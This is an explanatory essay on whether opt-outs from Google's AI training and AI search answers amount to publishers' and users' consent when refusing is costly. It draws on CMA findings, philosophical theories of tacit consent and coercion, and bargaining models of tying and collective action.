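# Does an Opt-Out Count as Consent When Refusing AI Is Too Costly?

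## What an opt-out is and what refusal can cost

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) need large amounts of text, images and personal data, much of which belongs to or describes others. They often offer an opt-out instead of asking permission first. An opt-out is a rule that allows use unless the affected party objects, and some companies treat everyone who has not objected as willing.

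A local newspaper's editors may dislike AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows on its search pages, because a reader who gets the gist from the summary may never visit the newspaper's site. But Google Search also brings the newspaper many of its readers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in a January 2026 consultation paper, *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, that Google Search and Discover, Google's article feed, supply 37% of news publishers' online referrals, more than all other outside sources together. The CMA concluded that publishers have "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled".

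So the editors stay in, and Google can reply that nobody forced them to. Does having an opt-out mean that those who stay in have consented? From the outside, an editor who likes the summaries looks the same as one who has never heard of the setting, or one who detests the summaries but stays in because opting out would lose too many readers.

### Opt-in and opt-out

Unlike an opt-out, an opt-in bars use until the affected party agrees. The two rules differ in how they treat people who do nothing. Suppose that among the owners of 1,000 websites, 100 would agree if asked, 100 would take the trouble to refuse, and 800 would not respond. An AI company may use 100 of the sites under an opt-in and 900 under an opt-out, even though the owners' opinions are the same in both cases.

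The cost of refusal is what a party loses by saying no instead of yes, and it can be high or low under either an opt-in or an opt-out. An app that will not open until the user ticks "I agree" uses an opt-in, and a user who refuses loses the whole app. A setting that stops AI training with one click and changes nothing else is an opt-out that people can use with almost no loss.

### From crawl to AI answer

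What a publisher can refuse depends on what happens to an article after it goes online. Suppose the newspaper reports that the town council will close a swimming pool. Google copies the report using Googlebot, its main crawler, which is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Google uses these copies for ordinary search results, but according to the CMA it also uses them for AI features in Search, for AI products outside Search, and to develop the models behind both.

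Google then adds the page to its index, the catalogue from which it draws search results. When somebody searches for the pool, the article can appear as a headline and link above a short extract, called a snippet. Steptoe, a law firm, describes a degree of quid pro quo in which publishers allow crawling and indexing because Google sends users back to their sites.

The same search may also produce an AI answer, either in an AI Overview or in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Both rely on grounding, which means fetching content when someone asks a question so that the model can base its answer on it. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, explains that the system may run several related searches for a single question. For the swimming pool, it might look up the closing date, the council's reasons and the nearest alternative, then write a paragraph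 from several pages and link to them. A page can be linked there only if it is indexed and eligible for a snippet. The reader may learn enough from the AI answer that they never open the article.

Training uses the article differently. A computer runs through a vast body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is a later, narrower round of training. The finished model does not need to look the article up, because whatever the article contributed is already in the parameters, and this makes training hard to undo. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the June decision that shares its title with the January consultation, reports Google's statement that it could not feasibly remove content already added to the models behind its AI search features. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*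 do not require it to. A publisher who refuses grounding can expect the pool story to drop out of future AI answers, but a publisher who refuses training after the story has been used can only keep it out of later training.

### The controls, and what they do to ordinary search

The least selective way to opt out is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists what crawlers may visit. The file can't block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator complies. Disallowing Googlebot withholds new articles from both AI answers and ordinary search, because Google has no separate crawler for its AI search features. Google's reason, given in its guide, is that AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". The CMA notes that separate crawlers would let publishers withhold consent for particular uses at the point of crawling.

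Google-Extended is also an entry in robots.txt, although no crawler of that name exists. Googlebot copies the page as before, and the entry tells Google what it may not do with the copy afterwards: train its Gemini models, or ground answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, its platform for businesses that build on those models. Setting it costs nothing in ordinary search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024) quotes Google's assurance that it affects neither a site's inclusion nor its ranking. But it does not stop AI Overviews or AI Mode either, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, points out. The newspaper's editors could set it and find the summary of their pool story still there the next morning. (Google now also directs site owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models behind its AI search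 answers. Grounding those answers remains outside its reach.)

For a long time, editors had to use tags in a page's code to keep an article out of AI answers. The nosnippet tag removes the text extract from search results. Under Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, it also prevents the page's content from being used as a direct input to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Editors can instead use max-snippet to limit the number of characters, or data-nosnippet to exclude chosen passages. All three controls apply to both ordinary results and AI answers, so an editor cannot use them to keep an extract in the ordinary results while withholding the same words from the AI answer.

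The tag therefore makes the pool story less visible. The story stays in the results as little more than a headline, without the text that helps searchers decide whether to click. The CMA thinks it is also likely to rank lower. It cites research by Google in which a reduced display, broadly like the one nosnippet produces, cut traffic to publishers by 45%. Google provides 37 of every 100 referrals to the newspaper, so if that figure held for all of them, the newspaper would lose about 17. This is only a guide to scale, because Google published the research in February 2019, before Search had AI answers. It did so in a blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, and it had an interest in showing how much snippets help publishers.

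The noindex tag removes the page from Google Search altogether, including AI answers. If the newspaper applies the tag to its whole site, it loses all 37 referrals. The CMA cites an internal document in which an unnamed publisher estimated that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions.

Googlebot finds the tags only when it reads the page, so if an editor blocks Googlebot in robots.txt and also adds noindex, the crawler will not find the noindex tag.

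Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that since 31 August 2026 every website has also had a switch that removes it from Google's AI search answers but keeps its ordinary snippets. Publishers still can't refuse some uses separately. The switch covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google-Extended covers both training and grounding in Gemini. Many publishers and other respondents asked the CMA for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding. Google objected that publishers would then accept grounding outside Search to keep the traffic but refuse the training that makes the products possible, which it called free-riding. The CMA did not order separate controls. It worried that more switches within Search would make the controls too complicated for publishers to choose well, and it had seen no evidence that its concerns required further separation outside Search.

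### Effort, lost benefits and exclusion

Refusing can take effort from the outset, because somebody has to learn that the option exists, work out what it covers and act. In the summer of 2026, Google emailed users to say that it would start training models on their data from Search, Maps, Translate and several other services. Many recipients missed the email, whose subject line did not mention AI, according to *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026). Website owners face a similar problem. PPC Land, a marketing news site, argues that small operators with no one to follow Google's product announcements are the least able to use a control they must first notice. Even a correct tag takes time to work, because Google may take several days to several months to crawl a page again.

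A refuser may also keep a service but lose a benefit that came with it, as the newspaper does when it uses nosnippet. Google's change over the summer had a similar effect on individuals. Users who wanted to keep their searches out of AI training had to switch off their search history. They could still search, but they gave up the record of past searches. On 30 November, Google announced a setting that separates the two choices (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026), which it plans to extend worldwide over the coming months.

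With exclusion, the refuser loses the service itself. This happens when a website that depends on search uses noindex, or when an app user can reject new terms only by closing the account. The distinction between exclusion and a lost benefit is not sharp, because a newspaper that depends on advertising might not survive a 45% fall in its search traffic, even if Google still listed all its articles.

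Who refuses also matters. A firm that refuses loses traffic and revenue, but it can estimate the loss, pay a lawyer to read the terms and perhaps sell a licence instead. The material it withholds is usually something it published on purpose. A person may be withholding searches or locations that were never meant for an audience, and the loss is often harder to put in money terms. Someone who leaves a social network to keep old posts out of a training set also leaves the friends and groups on it. An employee who objects to a workplace tool that feeds conversations to an AI model may be putting a job at risk. Some people are in both positions. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, which includes a freelance illustrator whose online portfolio brings in commissions. If she takes the portfolio down to keep crawlers out, clients can't see it either.

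### Consent or a right to object

Companies differ in what they claim an opt-out means. Some treat users who could have refused and didn't as having consented. Others justify the use on another ground, for instance that the law already permits it, and offer the opt-out only as a way to object, without claiming that everyone else has agreed. European data-protection law distinguishes consent from the right to object.

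In practice, the distinction between an opt-out and consent is not always clear. Google's users could refuse, though they would lose their search history, yet in August a class-action law firm announced that it was investigating the company for training on those histories without affirmative consent, Smalley reports. The wording of the British rule for publishers changed between the draft and the final text. In January the CMA wrote of information that would help publishers decide "whether to give consent", a phrase that Tobitt (2026) quotes in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*. In the CMA's final notes, publishers decide whether to exercise the controls. Some respondents to the consultation wanted Google to have to obtain explicit consent through an opt-in. They told the CMA that publishers had agreed to crawling so that Google could list and link to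 their pages, and that generative AI goes beyond that agreement.

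## When silence or a hard choice counts as consent: the philosophical arguments

Political philosophers have long argued about silent consent. They asked why people should obey a government that nobody had asked them to accept, and one answer was that people accept it by staying. An AI company reasons the same way if it assumes that people who could have opted out, but didn't, have agreed.

The best-known version is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent to its laws. That includes a landowner, a lodger who stays for a week and someone "barely travelling freely on the highway". But the obligation ends when the enjoyment ends, and only an express promise makes anyone a permanent member of a society. By this reasoning, a newspaper that lets Googlebot crawl its site accepts Google's terms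 for as long as it stays in the index. The same reasoning does not easily justify a permanent licence for training, which the newspaper can't undo by leaving the index.

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that most people can't really leave their country. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages isn't free to leave. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and can get off only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

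Unlike the sleeping man, a news publisher acted deliberately when it put its site online, and it wanted Google to list it. But many newspapers built their readership on search before Google added AI answers, so they agreed, if they agreed to anything, to an earlier set of rules. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince and its laws. A person who launches a website today after reading Google's guide is much closer to that foreigner. Hume also held that we can infer consent only from people who think the matter depends on their choice. A blogger who assumes that AI companies will take her posts whatever she does therefore does not consent by doing nothing.

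### Five conditions for silence

A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), accepts that silence can be consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that the next meeting, which everyone must attend, will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. When nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change and have a duty to come on Tuesday. For Simmons, to consent is to knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily give someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter may act. Silence counts as consent only under five conditions, which he first published in a 1976 article.

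The first condition is that the situation clearly calls for consent and the silent person knows it. A national newspaper's lawyers probably know how Google uses articles, but the volunteer who runs a village football club's website may not. Even the lawyers' silence is ambiguous, because for years publishers left Googlebot unblocked to appear in search results, and now leaving it unblocked also puts their articles into AI answers.

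Simmons's second condition requires a reasonable period when objections are invited or clearly appropriate, and a known way of making them. Google does not invite objections before Googlebot copies the report about the swimming pool. A site owner can set a control at any time, which perhaps makes up for the missing invitation, but it does not protect articles that Google used before the control existed.

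Third, people must be able to tell when it is too late to object. Grounding hardly has such a point, since a publisher can withdraw at any time. For training, it comes when the article is used to train a model, and an editor normally can't tell when that happens.

The fourth condition is that objecting must be reasonably easy. It would fail if board members could dissent only by doing a perfect back handspring. Adding a line to robots.txt or changing a switch in Google's settings is much easier than that for someone who knows where to look.

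The fifth condition, that the consequences of dissent must not be "extremely detrimental" to the person who might object, matters most here. Simmons imagines a chairman who asks objectors to show their disagreement by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Silence would not count as consent in that case, or if objectors had to resign and forfeit their company benefits. It would still count if members kept quiet only because they were nervous of the chairman or feared losing a lift to the station.

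A newspaper that can refuse only by using noindex, and so would lose all its Google traffic, looks much like the board member who must resign. Nosnippet is harder to classify, because losing roughly 17 of every 100 referrals is far worse than missing a lift, but many newspapers would survive it. Simmons admits that he can't draw the line precisely. The switch that Google introduced in August 2026 doesn't affect the ordinary extract, so a publisher who uses it may lose little more than the links in AI answers. An editor's silence could therefore meet the fifth condition after the switch was introduced, even if it didn't before.

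If a condition fails, we can't infer either agreement or objection from silence. The editor who likes AI Overviews may be willing, and can say so. Simmons allows that the conditions no longer matter if people confirm that they meant their silence as consent.

### Staying for other reasons

Joseph Tussman, another consent theorist, thought philosophers worried too much about unpleasant alternatives. In his view, if people understand that staying in a country means accepting its government, then staying is consent, even if emigration would be miserable. To deny this, he wrote, is "to confuse convenience with necessity". Simmons answered that emigration would be a disaster for many people, even if a small one, because they often value their home, family and friends above everything else and can't take them along. Somebody who would have to leave a social network to protect old posts faces a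 milder form of the same problem.

Simmons also doubted that staying somewhere voluntarily was enough for consent, since people can do so without meaning to grant anyone a right. An editor may keep a newspaper in Google for the sake of its readers without intending to license its articles for AI.

Some philosophers require less for consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can overturn. Google could start from that presumption, but it needs some basis, and in the earlier example of 1,000 websites, nothing suggests that most of the 800 silent owners are willing. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, explores tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. On that definition, every site that leaves the controls alone has consented. But Cíbik is writing about political legitimacy,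 and a state has to apply one set of laws to everybody within it, whereas Google can include one website and leave out another.

A different argument in Locke may suit Google better. Simmons thinks Locke mistook the enjoyment of benefits for consent. People who accept the benefits of a shared scheme may owe it something in fairness, even if they never agreed to anything. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play and limited it to schemes that are just and benefit everyone involved. Google's complaint to the CMA about free-riding is an argument of this type. If it is a good argument, it shows that publishers owe Google something in return for readers, but not that they consented, and Google would still have to show that AI training is a fair exchange.

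### Threats, offers and baselines

Someone can also say yes out loud without giving valid consent, as when a robber demands a wallet and the victim agrees. So switching to an opt-in doesn't solve the problem of costly refusal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) set the framework for most of the modern debate. Roughly, A coerces B if A credibly says that A will cause a bad consequence if B takes a certain action, and B avoids the action partly for that reason. But ordinary trade has the same form, since a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you pay, just as a robber will hurt you unless you hand over your valuables.

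We can tell a threat from an offer by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation against which we judge whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. The robber's proposal is a threat because passers-by normally keep their valuables without getting hurt, while the travel agent's is an offer because people normally don't receive free holidays.

The same reasoning applies to nosnippet. The editor can stay in AI answers and keep the extract, or refuse and lose it, and prefers the first outcome. Google is threatening to take something away if the baseline is an ordinary listing with an extract, but if the baseline is no listing at all, Google is giving the editor something even when it shows only a headline.

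Nozick saw that the baseline could be unclear. Suppose a slave owner who regularly beats a slave offers one day to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would say that the slave acts under coercion. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is now the standard starting point, relies mainly on what ought to happen. He requires that the proposer threaten to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, often by violating a right, and that the recipient have no reasonable choice except to give in.

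### Acceptable alternatives

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because no alternative is acceptable, whether or not anyone is threatening them. In her best-known example, Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert and wants to leave. Nobody would stop her, but her staying is not voluntary because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence and couldn't leave if she tried, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and has never wanted to go.

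This is why two editors with the same controls and the same potential losses can get different results under Olsaretti's test. One keeps her newspaper in AI Overviews because she thinks the summaries bring in new readers. The other keeps his in because he can't risk losing the readers he has. Only his choice might fail the test, and it fails only if leaving AI Overviews is truly unacceptable, not just something he dislikes. Olsaretti judges this by an objective standard of well-being, which suits people better than newspapers.

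Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), was concerned with autonomy over a whole life. He imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as when to eat or sleep, and a woman on an island whose every thought goes into escaping a wild animal. Both make choices all day, but neither is autonomous, because neither has an adequate range of options. A publisher with one bad option among hundreds of business decisions is not in that position. Someone whose job, schooling and friendships all depend on services that demand data for AI is closer to it, although no single service put them there.

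### The patient who needs surgery

Nearly everyone thinks a patient can validly consent to an operation she needs to survive, which is a problem for the view that consent is invalid when refusing would be very harmful. Suppose a patient's appendix has burst, and her surgeon explains that she will almost certainly die without an operation. She signs the consent form because she doesn't want to die and has no acceptable alternative, so her choice isn't voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. But if her consent were invalid, the surgeon would wrong her by relying on it to operate, and the patients who most needed treatment couldn't authorise it.

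If serious consequences of refusing were enough to void consent, a patient with a burst appendix could not consent to surgery, a hungry person could not validly buy bread, and a drowning person could not validly hire a boat. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, warns that almost no real-world consent would be valid if bad background conditions were enough to undo it. So the consequences of refusing can't void a newspaper's consent by themselves, even if it would lose a third of its readers. A defender of Google could add that the company did not make newspapers depend on clicks and advertising, just as the surgeon did not make the appendix burst.

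Simmons can partly answer this objection, because his conditions describe when silence shows agreement, and the patient signed a form. But he justified the fifth condition by saying that a free choice requires freedom from the immediate threat of dire consequences, and death is a dire consequence whether a person consents by signing or by staying silent. He still has to explain why the patient is different from the robber's victim.

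### Who creates the cost

*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019) compares two versions of a case in which a customer wants to enter the VIP area of a nightclub that is short of money. In the first, the customer will stop coming if the owner refuses, which would cost the club $1,000. In the second, the customer threatens to spread false rumours, which would cost the club the same amount. The owner gives in both times, but Dougherty judges the consent valid only in the first case. The club needs the money just as badly in both cases, and the owner chooses just as voluntarily. The difference is that customers are allowed to take their business elsewhere but not to spread lies.

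Dougherty builds a principle from such cases. Consent is normally invalid if someone gives it only because another person has attached a penalty to refusing, and if the consenter can legitimately complain about how that penalty changed the incentives. The patient can't make this complaint about her surgeon, because nobody imposed death as a penalty for refusing. Her burst appendix would threaten her life even if the surgeon weren't there.

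Enoch makes the same point with a medical example. If a drug company will supply a life-saving drug only for a price, a patient who pays has validly consented, or at least has no complaint of coercion. If a thief steals the patient's supply and sells it back, the thief has coerced her. She needs the drug equally in both cases, but only in the second was it already hers. *Consent, Threats, and Offers* (Kiener 2019) reports that Millum and Garnett likewise measure coercion that undermines consent against what someone is already morally entitled to.

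Other philosophers focus on the person making the threat. White, in *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), discusses a coach and a prosecutor who are permitted to make certain threats because they are permitted to carry them out. White lists several theorists who connect the wrongness of a threat to the wrongness of carrying it out, including Pallikkathayil in *The Possibility of Choice* (2011).

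It is less clear that it matters whether the person seeking consent gains from it. Surgeons get paid, and their patients still consent. Dougherty describes a man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of concern for her. He isn't trying to manipulate her, but her consent is still invalid. Gain may instead show that someone is exploiting a person in a weak position, as when a surgeon demands a patient's house as a fee. We can condemn that without deciding that the patient never agreed to the operation.

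Dougherty and Wertheimer disagree about how severe a threatened penalty must be to invalidate consent. Wertheimer thinks the threat must leave its victim no reasonable choice. Dougherty sets no minimum severity, as long as the penalty caused the consent. If he is right, publishers do not need to prove that exclusion would ruin them. Even a small penalty would invalidate their consent if it caused them to agree and Google had no right to attach it to refusal. But if Google had that right, proof of ruin would not be enough under Dougherty's principle.

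The surgery case also differs from the newspaper's in what is being agreed to, because the patient consents to the very thing that will save her. Suppose instead that the surgeon will operate only if she also gives her medical history to a drug company. Her consent to the operation is still valid. Whether her consent to share the records is valid depends on whether a surgeon may refuse to operate for that reason, and most people would say not. The newspaper's position under nosnippet was closer to this version. Extracts in search results do not require AI answers, but under the tag the newspaper could keep its extracts only if it also allowed its work to be used in AI answers. Google could reply that AI is part of Search, so it never joined two separate things. That reply is weaker now that the company has a switch that separates them.

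Sometimes pressure from one company leads a publisher to make a deal with another. Suppose one company's AI answers cut a newspaper's traffic, and the newspaper licenses its archive to an unrelated AI developer to cover the loss. Enoch discusses a man who hires a bodyguard because a thug has threatened him. The man owes the bodyguard the fee because the bodyguard had no duty to him to stop the thug from making the threat. The licence would be valid for the same reason, unless the developer was working with the company that cut the newspaper's traffic.

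### Is a search listing a favour?

Google's claim rests on the lowest baseline, which is no listing at all. Google crawls the web at its own expense, charges nothing for ordinary listings and never promised anyone readers. Against that baseline, publishers who accept AI answers gain a full entry, and those who use nosnippet still gain a bare headline, so both are better off than they would be without Google. Google would then be like the customer who is free to stop going to the nightclub.

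Publishers would argue from what usually happens, since Google has shown their articles with extracts for years and they have planned around the traffic. A case of Nozick's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* supports their argument. A dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict announces one day that he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick counts this as a threat to cut off the usual supply, even though nobody owes the addict drugs.

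Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events in this way. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his view, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Google could say its change to Search is like a price rise. Publishers used to get a listing in return for letting Google show an extract, and now they must also let it use their articles in AI answers. It isn't obvious whether Google is more like the dealer or the merchant. The dealer demands a crime, which may be why his proposal looks so much like a threat.

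Custom is also a poor guide to whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. After a few more years, AI answers will be the norm, and a company that had kept up a threat for long enough could present it as an offer. But a slave owner's proposal to skip a beating isn't an offer just because he has long beaten the slave.

So the publishers need an argument about what Google ought to do. They might say that a listing is part of a trade rather than a gift, because Search would be empty if websites did not let Google copy them. That seems right, and it fits Steptoe's description of a quid pro quo. But people who trade with each other are usually free to ask for new terms.

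They have a better argument based on dependence. Joan McGregor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that a stronger party can coerce a weaker one in a market without any baseline. This requires that the weaker party has nowhere else to go, that the stronger party controls whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm, and that it takes advantage of this. The CMA's view that publishers have "no realistic option" but to allow crawling is relevant to the first requirement. But a fall in revenue may not be the kind of harm McGregor has in mind, since her examples are loss of life, health and security.

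David Zimmerman argues that whether an offer is coercive depends partly on why the weaker party has no better option. In his example, a destitute woman on an island accepts work for very low pay. If the employer merely found her there, he may be exploiting her. If he has also stopped people from building boats, Zimmerman calls the job offer coercive, because we should compare it with the situation she would be in without his interference. For the newspaper, it would matter whether Google simply built a search engine that readers preferred or also kept rivals from growing. Philosophical argument can't settle that question, because the answer depends on facts about Google's bargaining power and how Google acquired it.

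Law can answer part of the question. Once a regulator gives publishers the right to refuse AI answers and keep their ordinary listing, a company that removes the listing leaves them worse off than they are entitled to be. Without such a rule, the argument risks being circular: publishers are entitled to a listing because they never consented to the new terms, and they never consented because they are entitled to a listing. Dougherty avoids this by first settling, on separate grounds, whether it is wrong to penalize refusal. For search, those grounds might come from competition law or an argument about the duties of powerful firms.

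Enoch thinks people always consent to one thing rather than another. The editor who kept the extract agreed to AI answers rather than a bare headline, but not to AI answers rather than an ordinary listing, because Google did not offer that choice. Which comparison counts depends on what Google owes the editor. Similarly, people who kept their search history on in the summer of 2026 accepted training rather than lose the history.

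The August switch gives editors the choice they lacked. A publisher who uses it loses the links in AI answers, but this is hardly a penalty, because the publisher has refused to let Google build those answers from its articles. Its readers may still get the gist of the swimming-pool story from an AI answer based on a rival's report. The publisher would suffer that loss whether or not it refused, unless its rivals refused too.

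### Companies and persons

Philosophers developed most of these ideas for human beings, and some do not apply to companies. Frankfurt's view that a coercive threat arouses an overpowering desire to escape doesn't clearly apply to a company, which can't feel terror. A company also has no life to lead in Raz's sense, although its staff do. If a newspaper closes, its reporters lose their jobs and a town may lose its only source of council news, which harms people even if no person was coerced.

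Entitlements transfer more easily to companies, which own things, make contracts and can complain when someone breaks the rules. Dougherty's nightclub example does not depend on human frailty. It would be odd to say that a threat of false rumours invalidates consent when one person owns the club, but not once she turns it into a company.

Companies raise the question of who is consenting. Simmons requires a deliberate act, and in a company someone with authority has to perform it. A contractor who copied a robots.txt file from an old website has not thereby licensed a newspaper's archive. People can also give away only their own rights. A publisher may be able to permit the use of its own articles, but it can't waive the rights of the swimmers quoted in them or of a photographer who kept the copyright in a picture. When a person opts out of a social network's AI training, friends' posts about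 that person may still be used.

Individuals also have a stronger claim because the law often gives them rights over personal data that a company doesn't have over its business information. In Europe, for example, their consent must be "freely given".

### Tests for the evidence

- **Knowledge.** Did the party know about the use, and know that the company would treat silence as agreement?
- **Opportunity.** Could it object without unreasonable effort, and before the use became irreversible?
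- **Cost.** What did it lose by refusing, beyond the thing it refused?
- **Source of the cost.** Did the company that wanted the data attach that loss to refusal, and was it entitled to do so?
- **Reason for staying.** Would the party still have agreed if refusal had cost it little or nothing?
- **Authority.** Did the rights belong to whoever stayed silent or said yes?

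## Why a dominant platform can make refusal costly: the economics

The cost of refusing depends on what each side has left if there is no deal, which economists call its outside option. A strong platform can worsen a publisher's outside option by choosing what to withhold if the publisher refuses.

### A bargain over links and AI

Suppose that links in search results are worth £9,000 a month to a publisher and £1,000 a month to the platform. Letting the platform use the publisher's articles for AI costs the publisher £1,000 a month in lost visits and gives the platform £3,000 a month. These numbers are invented.

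Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution to predict the price two sides will agree on. In this solution, if the sides have equal bargaining power and can pay each other, each gains the same amount over what it would get without a deal. *Upstream competition and exclusive content provision in media markets* (2025), which models media firms that sell content to distributors, treats equal power as the midpoint between two extremes in which one side or the other makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

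First, suppose the platform will list the publisher whatever it decides about AI. If the talks about AI fail, the publisher still gets 9 from links and the platform still gets 1. A deal would add 2 in total, because the platform gains 3 and the publisher loses 1. For each side to gain 1, the platform must pay the publisher 2, which covers the publisher's loss of 1 and leaves it a profit of 1. The publisher ends up with 10 and the platform with 2.

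Now suppose the platform lists only publishers that also accept AI use. This is tying, which means making one thing available only to those who also accept another. If the talks fail, both sides get nothing. If they succeed, the publisher has 8 before any payment (9 from links, minus 1) and the platform has 4 (1 from links, plus 3). Splitting the total of 12 equally gives each side 6, so the publisher would have to pay the platform 2. Without tying, the platform would have paid the publisher 2 for AI use.

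Google doesn't charge publishers for ordinary listings, so suppose the platform can't charge the publisher either. The lowest price it can offer for the articles is then zero, so the publisher licenses them for nothing and ends up with 8 instead of 10. The publisher still accepts because refusing would cost it 8. Without the tie, it would lose only the profit of 1 on the AI deal.

The tie matters here only because links are free. If the platform could charge for links, and the two sides split the links' total value of 10 equally, the publisher would pay 4. It would also receive 2 for AI use, so it would again pay 2 overall, with or without a tie. A defender of Google could therefore say that publishers had been getting their listings cheaply, and that AI use is a way of paying for them.

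Bargaining power alone would not have the same effect. A platform that lists every publisher but makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for AI use still has to pay at least 1, because the publisher can refuse and keep its 9. A tie can even lead to AI use that costs the publisher more than it gives the platform. If the cost is 5 and the gain is 3, no price for AI use alone would suit both. With the tie and no payment, the publisher still agrees, because agreeing leaves it with 4 and refusing leaves it with nothing.

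How much the tie hurts the publisher depends on which side needs the other more. If a rival search engine could replace 6 of the 9 that the links are worth to the publisher, the platform would have to pay 1 despite the tie. If the links were also worth 9 to the platform, it would have to pay 2, the same as without a tie. But Google loses very little when one newspaper disappears from its results.

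*A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) argues that Google did tie search listings to AI use. It describes Google as a monopsonist, a buyer with market power, because publishers supply the pages Google needs and have no comparable source of search traffic. It also notes that Google has signed relatively few licences for AI use, with Reddit and Stack Overflow the notable exceptions. Publishers say Google is under less pressure to pay because it crawls for search and AI together. The shortage of licences fits the model, but Google would also avoid paying if it thought the law already let it use the articles.

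Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, adds that a tie can hurt Google's rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic can't offer publishers comparable search traffic, so they have to pay for content that Google gets free.

A platform can make the same demand of individuals. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Reddit and Meta as platforms that require users to grant training rights in order to take part. A user who leaves loses every contact on the platform, but one departure barely affects the platform. Individuals also do badly when companies sell data in bulk. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) counts 24 major data deals, of which only 7 pay the people who created the data. Journalists at Le Monde are an exception because their union won them a quarter of the revenue.

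### The publishers' dilemma

Ending the tie might not lead publishers to leave, even if they would all be better off without AI answers. Each entry in this table is one publisher's income, assuming that leaving carries no penalty in ordinary search. The numbers are again invented.

| | The other publishers stay | The other publishers leave |
|---|---:|---:|
| This publisher stays in AI answers | 80 | 110 |
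| This publisher leaves AI answers | 65 | 95 |

If the others stay, the publisher earns 80 by staying and 65 by leaving. If the others leave, it earns 110 by staying and 95 by leaving. Staying earns it 15 more either way. In this prisoner's dilemma, every publisher reasons the same way, so they all stay and earn 80 each, although they would earn 95 each if they all left.

A publisher that opts out alone does badly because the AI can still answer from other publishers' reporting. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) found that an average of 22.4 publishers had reported each news fact cited in its data. A newspaper that withholds such a fact loses its link in the answer, but readers still get the fact. A local paper that was the only one to report that a swimming pool was closing would have more power to keep that fact out of the answer. If every publisher opted out, AI answers would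 have much less to draw on, and more readers would have to click through to publishers' sites.

Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, predicted that publishers would have little reason to opt out, because sites cited in AI Overviews get more clicks than sites that aren't. They also think it is "beside the point" whose articles Google uses as long as the answers keep readers on Google. Their prediction has held up so far. Liu found that very few sites opted out in the first eleven weeks after the August switch.

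The tie to search and the publishers' dilemma are separate obstacles to leaving. Suppose a publisher that leaves also loses 30 in ordinary search, so that it gets 35 if it leaves alone and 65 if everyone leaves. Publishers would then rather stay even if they could coordinate. Without that loss, they would rather all leave together, but each would still choose to stay.

A publisher may still gain from an opt-out it never uses. Liu points out that under the tie, publishers could not credibly threaten to withhold articles, because doing so meant giving up search traffic. Now they can, although the threat is worth little to a site that Google can easily replace.

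### Contracts that affect everyone else

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies one party (the principal) offering contracts to many others (the agents), when each agent's contract affects the rest. The principal earns the total gain minus whatever the agents could get by refusing, so it has a reason to make refusal less attractive, even if this reduces the total gain. When each agent who signs makes those who refuse worse off, more agents sign than would maximize the total gain.

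In the table, a publisher that refuses gets 95 if the others also refuse, but only 65 if they accept. When the others accept, the platform only has to offer a publisher more than 65 to keep it. The platform can therefore keep every publisher without paying them, even though each is 15 worse off than if all had refused.

Segal judges "too many" by the combined gains of the principal and the agents. If AI answers are worth 20 per publisher to the platform and cost each publisher 15, they produce a net gain of 5 per publisher, and the dispute is about how to share the money. This measure leaves out readers, who may like the answers.

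Segal also considers a principal that can make each contract depend on how everyone responds. Its best strategy is to propose the arrangement with the largest total gain and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest possible punishment. An arrangement can therefore be efficient even when the principal has made refusal as costly as possible, so efficiency is not evidence of consent.

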